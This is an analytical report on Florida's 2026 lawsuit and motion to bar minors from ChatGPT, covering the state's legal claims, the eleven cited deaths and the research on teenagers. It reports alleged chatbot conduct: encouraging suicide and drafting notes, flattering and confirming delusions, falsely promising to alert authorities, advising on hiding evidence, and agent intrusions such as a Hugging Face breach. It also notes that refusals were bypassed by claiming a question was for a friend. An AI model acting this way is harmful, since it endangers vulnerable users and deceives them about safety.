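# Florida's demand that OpenAI exclude minors from ChatGPT

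## The lawsuit and the request to keep minors off ChatGPT

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to keep everyone under 18 in Florida off ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The request is part of a lawsuit the state filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants the restriction in place before trial, so it has asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that binds a party while the case is undecided.

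ChatGPT answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use it to write computer code, plan meals, ask about their health and discuss personal problems, and a limited version is free. It has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the 1 June document that opened the lawsuit. The office cites no source for either number.

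In its June lawsuit, Florida asked that OpenAI be required to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. In a separate motion on 28 September, the state asked that OpenAI keep all minors, meaning anyone under 18, off ChatGPT.

### From the investigation to the motion

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026. He wrote on X that the company's activities had "hurt kids" and had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" at Florida State University (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office later widened the investigation to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The lawsuit is a civil case, so OpenAI and Altman could lose money and some freedom in how they run the product.

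Florida filed the complaint on 1 June in the circuit court for Highlands County, a largely rural county in the middle of the state. It said its claims arose there and that the county has thousands of ChatGPT users, reasoning that would apply to most Florida counties. The defendants are Altman personally and five linked OpenAI entities, from the nonprofit foundation at the top to the company that manages ChatGPT subscriptions. The state alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production.

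Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's office focused on children from the first day. In its press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the office accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

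The complaint makes ten legal claims, or counts. Four are brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. Two allege negligence, one ordinary and one gross. Two treat ChatGPT as a defective product, one for its design and one for its lack of warnings. The ninth alleges fraud and is the only count that does not name Altman. The tenth calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. All ten rely on the same 171 paragraphs of alleged facts, which include suicides, shootings and claims about teenagers' dependence on the chatbot.

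OpenAI moved the case to federal court, a step called removal. US law allows removal on several grounds, including that a claim arises under federal law. The most likely basis for that argument was the complaint's fourth count, which borrows its standards from a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Florida had drafted the complaint to guard against removal. It declared that it was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy, and it repeated the disclaimer in the fourth count.

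A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court in a ruling on the state's consumer protection claims, as Dickerson reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). A Florida state judge will therefore decide on the request to keep minors off ChatGPT, mostly under Florida law, although the US Constitution and any federal statute that overrides state law also apply.

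Two weeks after Dickerson's report, Uthmeier filed the motion in Highlands County. Some of the first headlines called it a request for an emergency order, including *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). Walker and Lotz (2026) corrected their story, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, to say that the state had requested a temporary injunction, not an emergency one. Even a temporary injunction could last until the end of the trial. Florida has demanded a jury trial on ten counts against six defendants, so a 16-year-old shut out by the order might well turn 18 before the verdict.

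OpenAI's public reply did not address minors in the parts that Walker and Lotz quote. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told them that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". As of 5 December 2026, there were no news reports of a written response to the motion, a hearing or a ruling. County court filings can go unreported for weeks, so a response may already exist, but a ruling against a company of this size would be more likely to make the news.

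### The laws Florida relies on

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, as well as unconscionable ones and unfair methods of competition. The provisions that the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes don't mention artificial intelligence or set a minimum age. Courts have interpreted the act's broad terms over the years, and the act requires them to read it liberally in favour of consumers. The state reads it as covering free services as well as paid ones, because users of the free version provide valuable data in return.

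Florida courts have defined an unfair practice in two ways, and the state invokes both. Under the older definition, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. Under the newer one, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. The newer definition is harder to meet for a request to exclude all minors, because a court must consider what teenagers gain from ChatGPT as well as what they suffer, and whether families could have kept them away from it or made it safer themselves.

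A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida's main example concerning minors is OpenAI's advertising line that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". If the state proves that line false, the natural remedy is to make OpenAI stop using it or add a warning. Excluding minors from ChatGPT would require a further argument.

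The claim of unconscionability looks even weaker as a basis for exclusion. Florida law requires both that one side had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other side. The state argues that children have no realistic chance to negotiate the terms, which is true, as it is for almost every website a child visits.

A company that wilfully violates FDUTPA owes up to $10,000 per violation, and "wilfully" includes cases where it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Because ChatGPT has millions of users, the total penalty could depend far more on the number of violations than on the amount for each.

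COPPA is a narrower and more mechanical law. It governs the online collection of personal information from children under 13. It applies to operators of websites and online services directed to children, and to any other operator with "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child". Covered operators must tell parents in writing what they collect and how they use it, get parents' consent, let them see the data and refuse its further use, keep the data secure, and not require a child to give more information than an activity needs.

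The consent must be "verifiable", which means the statute requires any reasonable effort, given the available technology, to ensure that a parent receives the notice and gives permission before the company collects anything. The law does not require certainty, but a box that a ten-year-old can tick to say that a parent agrees would hardly count, because the effort is meant to reach the parent.

Florida is suing under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which makes breaking any other law against unfair or deceptive practices a violation of FDUTPA too. The state uses this clause to bring in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from the first message, even from people without an account, and stores what account holders tell ChatGPT for use in later conversations. The state says the data collected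 from children under 13 include their age, location, health details, and voice and video recordings. It also alleges that OpenAI neither notifies parents properly nor obtains their consent.

Much will depend on what OpenAI knows. The state alleges, "on information and belief", that the company has actual knowledge that children under 13 use ChatGPT and that they can register by entering a false date of birth. But knowing that some of its millions of users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child, and the statute refers to collecting information from "a child". OpenAI can argue that a false birth date keeps it from knowing that a user is a child. Florida can answer that a company which knows how easily children can register should not benefit from failing to check, and it can point to marketing that it says aims several of ChatGPT's functions at minors. If a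 court agreed that ChatGPT, or some part of it, was directed to children, the argument about knowledge would matter much less.

Whoever wins that argument, COPPA does little to support excluding all minors. It covers only children under 13, and even they may use an online service if the company has met its duties and a parent consents. The demand to keep teenagers aged 13 to 17 off ChatGPT must therefore rest on FDUTPA's general ban on unfair practices, the claims about a dangerous product, or public nuisance law.

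The Florida Attorney General's Office describes a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, which could cover almost anything, and Florida statutes let the attorney general sue to stop one. In the complaint, the state tied the nuisance to self-harm, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers. In the motion, it went further and called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", citing a danger to "global civilization", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts a report from the technology site Ars Technica. Such a danger is a reason to restrain the development of new models, but it has little to do with whether a fifteen-year-old should have access to the current one.

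### What the state wanted in June and what it wants now

Florida's June complaint ended with a "prayer for relief", the list of what the state wanted from the court if it won. It asked for findings that OpenAI had broken the law, civil penalties, damages, legal costs and three permanent orders. One would forbid the practices described in the complaint that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes. Another would forbid OpenAI to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or omit warnings about them. The third concerned data from children under 13 and closely followed COPPA's requirements for written notice, verifiable consent, parental access, limits on excessive demands for information, and security.

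The state did not ask the court in that list to exclude minors as such. Press coverage at the time reflected the same reading. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) focused on the civil penalties and the rule on under-13s' data, and mentioned other changes only in passing.

The motion goes further in several directions. As Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, and Walker and Lotz describe it, Florida wants the court to order that:

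- minors in Florida stay off ChatGPT;
- OpenAI collect no data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards;
- OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- ChatGPT drop human-like habits, including first-person language;
- ChatGPT stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged;
- OpenAI develop no new models without independent safety guardrails.

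The press accounts paraphrase Florida's request about minors without quoting it, and their different wordings could impose different duties on OpenAI. Stan writes that Florida wants the court "to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT". According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would stop OpenAI and Altman "from offering ChatGPT to minors". OpenAI controls what it offers, so it might satisfy an order about offering with adults-only terms of service and a serious check at registration. But it can control who uses ChatGPT only as far as it can tell users' ages, so it could breach an order about use every time a minor got through. Walker and Lotz report that Florida also faults the company for lacking adequate measures to prevent minors from accessing ChatGPT. That complaint suggests a third possible version, in which OpenAI would have to take adequate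 measures but not guarantee the result.

On any of these readings, Florida is asking for more on this point before trial than it specifically requested as final relief. OpenAI's lawyers can be expected to raise this, but the state's complaint offers an answer. In June, the state alleged that OpenAI's unfair practices included offering a product with "content unsuitable for children" without adequate age verification and making it easily accessible to children without parental consent. In the fraud count, it also alleged that ChatGPT "is not safe for teenagers in Florida to use". Because the complaint requested a general order against the practices it described, Florida can present the exclusion of minors as a way to carry out its original request.

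The answer is only partly convincing. A demand for age verification would still allow a teenage version of ChatGPT, or access for teenagers whose parents agree. The state argued in June that OpenAI had feasible alternative designs and could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". If a safer design is feasible, a court may ask why it should shut teenagers out instead of ordering that design. Florida might reply that the redesign will take time and that children need protection in the meantime, which is at least the right kind of argument for a temporary order.

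Florida's claim that the defendants have endorsed its request doesn't support excluding minors either. In the passage Stan quotes, Florida describes its motion as unusual because OpenAI and Altman have themselves "publicly endorsed" what it asks for. The endorsements are about slowing the development of powerful AI. Slashdot's repost mentions an essay by OpenAI, an open letter from 1,300 employees in the industry and a statement by Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September. None of these, as described there, calls for keeping teenagers off ChatGPT, which OpenAI was advertising as safe for them.

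The state has kept its June request about under-13s alongside the new one, but the two are hard to reconcile. If nobody under 18 may use ChatGPT, OpenAI has no permitted child users whose parents it could ask for consent. Under the consent rule, a mother could let her twelve-year-old practise Spanish with ChatGPT, but the exclusion would bar the child even with her permission. It would take away a decision that Florida wanted to give parents in June. It would also take that decision away from the parents of older teenagers, whose use has never required parental consent under COPPA.

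The consent rule would still matter if OpenAI excluded minors, because some children will get past any age check. The June version of the rule forbids collecting data from under-13s without consent, whether or not OpenAI knows their age, which is stricter than COPPA for a service aimed at the general public. If the motion keeps the June wording, OpenAI would violate the order with each under-13 it failed to identify. The rule would also apply to data the company already holds, because parents could refuse its further use. Age checks themselves also collect personal data, such as a photograph of a child's face, even from children whom OpenAI then turns away.

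The consent rule is probably most useful to the state as a fallback. A judge who finds a full exclusion too drastic could still grant this narrower order, which would require little more of OpenAI than a federal statute already requires of companies that knowingly deal with children. The motion has no similar fallback for teenagers aged 13 to 17. If the court refuses to exclude them, they would be covered only by the requests about honest advertising, human-like language and prolonged conversations, which Florida wants for users of every age.

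## The deaths and violent incidents the state cites

In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes eleven cases of death or violence in which it says ChatGPT played a part. Three are suicides, one is a death from drugs, and seven involve violence against other people. Only one of the eleven users, 16-year-old Adam Raine, was clearly a minor.

Except for the defendants' own public statements, the state pleads everything on "information and belief", meaning it thinks the facts are true but does not claim first-hand knowledge of them and has yet to prove them. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports of a court finding on ChatGPT's role in any of the eleven events.

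### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Florida takes nearly everything it says about his conversations from their lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, and cites no inquiry of its own into his death.

The parents allege that Adam told ChatGPT he was thinking of suicide, and that it continued the conversation, gave him practical help and drafted a farewell note. They say it also discouraged him from letting others see what he intended, and encouraged him again in the hours before he died. Florida adds that his distress was clear but that ChatGPT never refused to take part.

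OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards. It also said he had broken the terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue the conversation that made the helpline necessary. A court would need the full record to judge how often each happened, but Florida quotes only a few sentences of it.

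OpenAI's point about its terms of use may help it in California, but it is awkward in Florida, because if a 16-year-old could ignore the rule about parental permission, the rule was not protecting anyone. This is also a problem for the state, since an order that OpenAI could satisfy by rewriting its terms would protect minors no better.

As of 5 December, no news outlets had reported a verdict or settlement in the Raine case. California courts have combined many similar lawsuits in one coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Raine case may well be among them, since it makes the same kind of claim against the same company. Florida and eight other states are suing OpenAI over similar concerns, each in its own courts, so the first findings on ChatGPT's role in such deaths could come from outside Florida.

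### The other ten cases

Florida gives an age for only two of the eleven users, Zane Shamblin and Raine. Sam Nelson's age in the table comes from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, and the other ages come from news coverage of the events.

| User and age | Event | What Florida says ChatGPT did | Source Florida cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicide, 2025 | Encouraged and helped him | His parents' lawsuit |
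| Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18 | Mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Held extensive conversations beforehand | None |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Death from drugs, 2025 | Told him a combination was safe | Article on his parents' lawsuit |
| Phoenix Ikner, 20 | Florida State University shooting, 2025 | Answered questions related to the attack | Lawsuit by a victim's widow |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicide, 2025 | Approved of his intention | News report of his parents' claims |
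| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Suicide, 2025 | Insulted him and failed to alert anyone | Lawsuit over his death |
| Matthew Livelsberger, 37 | Explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel | Supplied information for the attack | None |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | Killing of his mother, then suicide, 2025 | Confirmed his delusions about her | None |
| Darron Lee, adult | His girlfriend's death | Discussed an innocent explanation for her injuries | News report of a court hearing |
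| Hisham Abugharbieh, adult | Deaths of two University of South Florida students, 2026 | Advised on hiding evidence | None |
| Samuel Whittemore, adult | Killing of his wife | Talked with him for hours a day as he became delusional | None |

Florida calls Sam Nelson a "Texas teen", while the headline of the article it cites describes him as a college student. Both descriptions are right, because he was 19. But the state goes straight from his death to the claim that ChatGPT is particularly dangerous for teenagers, so a reader could easily take him for a minor. The order Florida wants would apply only to users under 18, so it would not have covered him.

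Shamblin told ChatGPT repeatedly that he was about to end his life, and his parents say it responded with approval. According to the lawsuit over Enneking's death, ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but it alerted nobody when he did. If that is true, ChatGPT gave a false assurance about safety. Such an assurance is close to the core of Florida's deception claim, though it would have been just as false to a user of any age.

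Florida offers much less on most of the violent incidents. It names no source for five of them, and in the Tumbler Ridge case it doesn't say what ChatGPT told the user. Its examples from the Lee and Abugharbieh cases mainly concern covering up a killing, which is a serious allegation but not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone more likely to kill. The Soelberg case fits the state's theory better because Florida alleges that the chatbot strengthened the false belief behind the violence.

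The September motion seems to add little on this subject. Sutton's headline mentions harm to minors, but the new incidents Stan lists are computer intrusions by OpenAI's software agents, including a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Stan describes them, none involved a child using ChatGPT.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee and injured six others. The state identifies him as Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered a series of his questions that pointed towards an attack, the last of them minutes before the shooting.

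The state's complaint takes much of this from a federal lawsuit that Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed in May 2026. Joshi is suing both Ikner and OpenAI, so the federal court may have to decide how much each is to blame. OpenAI has denied enabling violence.

Florida's evidence is probably firmer in Ikner's case than in any other, because its own prosecutors have read his chat logs. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state's Office of Statewide Prosecution opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the logs, and said on 1 June that the investigation was continuing. PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues* reports that Uthmeier announced the investigation in a press release on 21 April.

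The case Florida has examined most closely concerns Ikner, who was 20. It may well support a claim that ChatGPT is dangerous to the public, but the order excluding minors would not have affected Ikner's access.

### What excluding minors would have changed

Even a perfectly enforced ban on minors would have changed nothing for most of the eleven. Shamblin, Enneking, Ikner and the older men were adults, so OpenAI could still have offered them ChatGPT. Nelson was also an adult when he died. A ban could have mattered to him only if he had come to rely on ChatGPT for advice about drugs before he turned 18, and Florida doesn't say when those conversations began.

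It is less clear whether Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT as a minor. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the shooting in February 2026, but OpenAI has said that it closed the user's account in June 2025 over violent content, so some of the conversations may date from before the user's eighteenth birthday. OpenAI also said that it found a second account after the attack, which means that closing the first had not kept the user off ChatGPT.

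A ban would have covered Adam Raine if he had lived in Florida. It might have saved his life if OpenAI had recognised him as a minor and he had not turned to another chatbot, though nobody can know. Other measures, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents, might also have saved him. His case is strong evidence that ChatGPT needed to treat a suicidal 16-year-old differently, but weaker evidence that it should turn away every 16-year-old, including those who want help with chemistry.

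The only incidents that the state says happened in Florida are the two university cases, and both concern adults. Enneking, who also lived in Florida, was an adult too. In its account of deaths and violence, the state does not identify any Florida minor who used ChatGPT. There may be some, but the omission is striking in a case about protecting Florida's children.

Florida could answer that the adult cases still count. If ChatGPT can draw a grown man deeper into a delusion, or approve of a 23-year-old's wish to die, there is little reason to expect it to do better with someone younger and less experienced. This inference is fair, and probably the best use the state can make of these cases. But it is a stronger argument for changing how ChatGPT behaves with everyone than for excluding minors, because most of the evidence comes from adults, whom the exclusion would not protect.

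In June, the state also accused OpenAI of harming children by giving information to school shooters, according to The Daily Record. Excluding minors from ChatGPT would keep attackers under 18 from using it to plan a school shooting, but not those 18 or older.

The record on minors is somewhat stronger than Florida's complaint suggests. The family of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, on the same day as the Enneking suit. Florida cites the Enneking case but not Lacey's. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit, over the death of a 15-year-old. Those two cases would support a request about minors better than several of the cases involving adults, though they too are allegations that no court is known to have tested.

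Even with those additions, the cases can't show how often ChatGPT harms teenagers. Millions of people use it, and some of them will be in crisis for reasons unrelated to it. To estimate the added risk, a court would need to compare teenagers who used ChatGPT with similar teenagers who didn't.

### The part played by GPT-4o

Florida says that Raine, Enneking, Nelson and Van Rootselaar all used the GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released in 2024. So did Allan Brooks, an adult whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that he had made world-changing mathematical discoveries. The state doesn't say which model the others used.

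It particularly blames ChatGPT's memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and so appear to know the user, and its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Together these could be dangerous for someone in despair, because the chatbot would keep returning to the person's dark thoughts and endorsing them.

The state also alleges that OpenAI rushed the model out. It says the company moved the launch up to the day before a rival Google release, cut safety testing from months to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida proves this, it would help show that OpenAI was careless in 2024.

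Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published that on 29 April 2025, about an update it had released a few days earlier and then reversed. Adam Raine died before that update came out, so it can't explain his death. Earlier versions may have been sycophantic too, but the admission doesn't prove that they were.

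OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than three months before Florida sued and seven before it filed the motion. The withdrawal has little effect on penalties or damages, since a company can owe money for a product it no longer offers, but it matters a good deal to a temporary injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm. A teenager who opens ChatGPT today talks to a different model, with safeguards OpenAI has added since Adam's death.

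Florida can reply that the danger comes from the design rather than one model. Memory, first-person language and a tendency to prolong conversations are not limited to GPT-4o, and the state says OpenAI built each new model to do more with less guidance. It bases that last claim on a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about GPT-5.5's ability to work through unclear problems. He was praising the model's general competence, and greater competence could just as well make a model better at recognising a user in danger.

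The state's later evidence includes a May 2026 article by a journalist who posed as someone planning a mass shooting and reported that ChatGPT gave him alarming advice. The University of South Florida deaths also date from 2026, though Florida doesn't say which model was involved. Both suggest that problems may have continued after GPT-4o, but neither involves a minor. Recent conversations between teenagers and the models now in use would be better evidence that teenagers are still in danger, but Florida's account of the eleven cases contains none.

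## The research on teenagers the state cites

In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites published surveys, experiments and tests of chatbots as evidence about teenagers in general. The research appears in two places, one about minors and one about how heavy AI use affects people's thinking. The office copies most of the numbers correctly, but it presents several of the studies as evidence about teenagers and ChatGPT even though they involved adults or looked only at companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

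### Dangerous advice

Florida's best evidence about minors comes from a test of ChatGPT itself, reported in *Fake Friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In July 2025 the group's researchers opened free accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds. "Bridget" was depressed and suicidal, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Posing as each teenager, the researchers talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours, using 20 prepared prompts and following up on its suggestions. They tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT.

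Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT gave Brad a plan for getting drunk. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes and wrote suicide notes for Bridget within 72. It refused some requests, but the researchers could get around refusals by claiming the question was for a friend or a presentation. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts.

The group's better-known figure, that 53% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful, comes from a second test. Researchers sent the same 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times each through OpenAI's API, an interface for programmers, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. They do not report giving the model the user's age. Only one prompt mentions a specific age, though several mention school or parents, so the 53% mostly reflects GPT-4o's responses to a user of unknown age.

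Registering as a 13-year-old seems to have provided little protection. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful response, compared with 45 in the accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The comparison is rough, because the researchers talked their way past refusals in the accounts, and OpenAI may give the model different instructions on its website than through the API.

The group's own staff decided which answers were harmful, and they used a broad standard that counted any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Some of the prompts were mild, such as one asking what "legal highs" are, which any search engine would answer. But a chatbot writing a suicide note for a 13-year-old would be harmful under a much narrower standard.

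Florida summarises the test fairly. It relies on a PBS news story, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), and repeats that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then detailed, personalised plans. But it also cites the group's report for a much broader claim: "Every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result". Florida says this result is that ChatGPT acts like a friend and then betrays vulnerable teenagers.

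ChatGPT did better in one of the studies the state cites. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested ten chatbots by posing as three troubled teenagers aged 14 to 16. Each teenager asked each chatbot to approve two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, counted 19 approvals out of 60 requests, although the paper's tables add up to 20. ChatGPT, which he had told to act as a therapist, approved one of the six ideas, while Nomi, a companion chatbot, approved five.

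Florida reports that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported dating a teacher 30% of the time, dropping out 40% of the time, and a depressed girl's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom 90% of the time. Each percentage is the share of the ten chatbots tested that approved, so 30% means that three chatbots approved of dating the teacher. Florida omits ChatGPT's own score and the fact that all ten chatbots opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine. ChatGPT approved of one proposal, probably the month in the bedroom, since nine of the ten chatbots approved of that.

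ChatGPT's score is also weak evidence of safety. Clark chose the chatbots for convenience, spoke to each for only 15 to 30 minutes at a time, and calls the work a small pilot study. He doesn't name the version of ChatGPT he used.

Florida also describes a test by the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, in which a chatbot encouraged a supposed teenager who was hearing voices to take a trip into the woods. The state uses the test to illustrate ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it doesn't name the chatbot, and the Stanford article it cites has "AI companions" in its title.

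Surveys of real teenagers provide some of the evidence missing from research that used invented ones. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. Among those users, 47.1% reported at least one kind of harm (Gallagher, 2026, *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*). Florida cites the figures for individual harms: about 32% said a chatbot had asked for uncomfortable personal information, 23% felt manipulated or pressured, 15% said it had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm, and 13% had seen suicidal messages.

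These numbers are worrying, but they don't measure how much of this happened on ChatGPT. Florida attributes them to "AI chatbots like ChatGPT", while Gallagher describes the same products as AI companions. A teenager's report that a chatbot encouraged self-harm is direct evidence of what the teenager saw, but it can't show whether any injury followed.

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a newer survey from Common Sense Media, has more to do with ChatGPT. A polling company questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Asked which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, far more than named any other. Among those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Many of these experiences probably involved ChatGPT, though the question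 covered every chatbot and anything from a crude joke to advice on self-harm.

Evidence on newer models is thinner and somewhat more encouraging. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, covers tests in which researchers posed as teenagers and disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly or gradually, as teenagers often do. Most chatbots offered crisis resources, and newer versions responded much better than earlier ones when the supposed teenager explicitly stated a wish to die. The review also describes serious failures, but its examples include the two 2025 tests that Florida cites. It reports a 44% rate of harmful responses for the suicidal 13-year-old, below the 53% for all three themes.

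### Dependence and loneliness

Florida alleges that minors have become addicted to ChatGPT and that it is replacing human relationships. The state first cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 33% used one for social purposes, from practising conversation to romance.

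Florida gives both numbers correctly. But the survey defined AI companions as digital friends or characters, such as those on Character.AI or Replika. ChatGPT counted only if a teenager used it as a companion, and the questionnaire excluded homework help. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with models such as ChatGPT, which would make the 72% too high. If so, more of the answers would be about ChatGPT, but fewer would be about companionship.

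Two more of Florida's figures describe only the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions. Of these, 33% had at least once chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person, and 24% had shared personal information with one. That is about 24% and 17% of all the teenagers surveyed. Florida says the figures concern "adolescent users" without specifying what they used, and it cites the figures in a passage about ChatGPT's lack of safeguards.

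The state also omits the more reassuring results. Among teenagers who used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI, and 6% spent less. About 39% had practised a social skill with a companion and then used it in real life. Two thirds of all the teenagers found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to friends.

Florida misapplies a sentence from the survey report. Robb and Mann wrote that sycophancy in AI companions, combined with missing safeguards, "creates a concerning environment for adolescent users", but Florida quotes this as a comment on ChatGPT. It also turns their advice that nobody under 18 should use AI companions into advice against using "ChatGPT and other AI" for companionship. That version is defensible, since the survey's definition included ChatGPT when used as a companion, but it covers only one use of ChatGPT. In 2025 Common Sense rated ChatGPT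 a "moderate risk" for teenagers and considered it relatively safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners, according to The Independent. It rated the risks of companion platforms "unacceptable" for minors.

Florida's least accurate citation is of a study from Drexel University. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. The writers gave their ages as 13 to 17. Florida says the study suggests that teenagers are becoming unhealthily attached to "AI such as ChatGPT". The researchers didn't study ChatGPT, and used another OpenAI model only to help identify the posts written by teenagers.

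The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so they found teenagers who were worried about their use. The posts describe lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how common such problems are or whether the chatbot caused them. Florida stresses that the teenagers displayed all six components of behavioural addiction, which include withdrawal and relapse. The researchers used those components to sort the posts and did not diagnose anyone. The posts can contain all six as a group even if no single teenager has them all.

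A follow-up from the same university, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that were relevant to teenagers. Users described benefits such as comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief. Some users apparently become attached even though they understand that they are talking to a machine, whereas Florida's complaint about human-like language rests partly on the idea that young users may not grasp this.

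The state says the Drexel findings corroborate a four-week trial of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. By the end, participants who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it.

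Florida reports this accurately but, in a passage about teenagers, never mentions that the participants' mean age was 39.9. Older participants were also more likely to end up emotionally dependent, so a court shouldn't assume the effects would be worse in young people.

The trial can't show that longer use caused the loneliness either, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but other differences between light and heavy users could explain the result. Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Florida mentions neither change. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes may have had another cause, such as the season.

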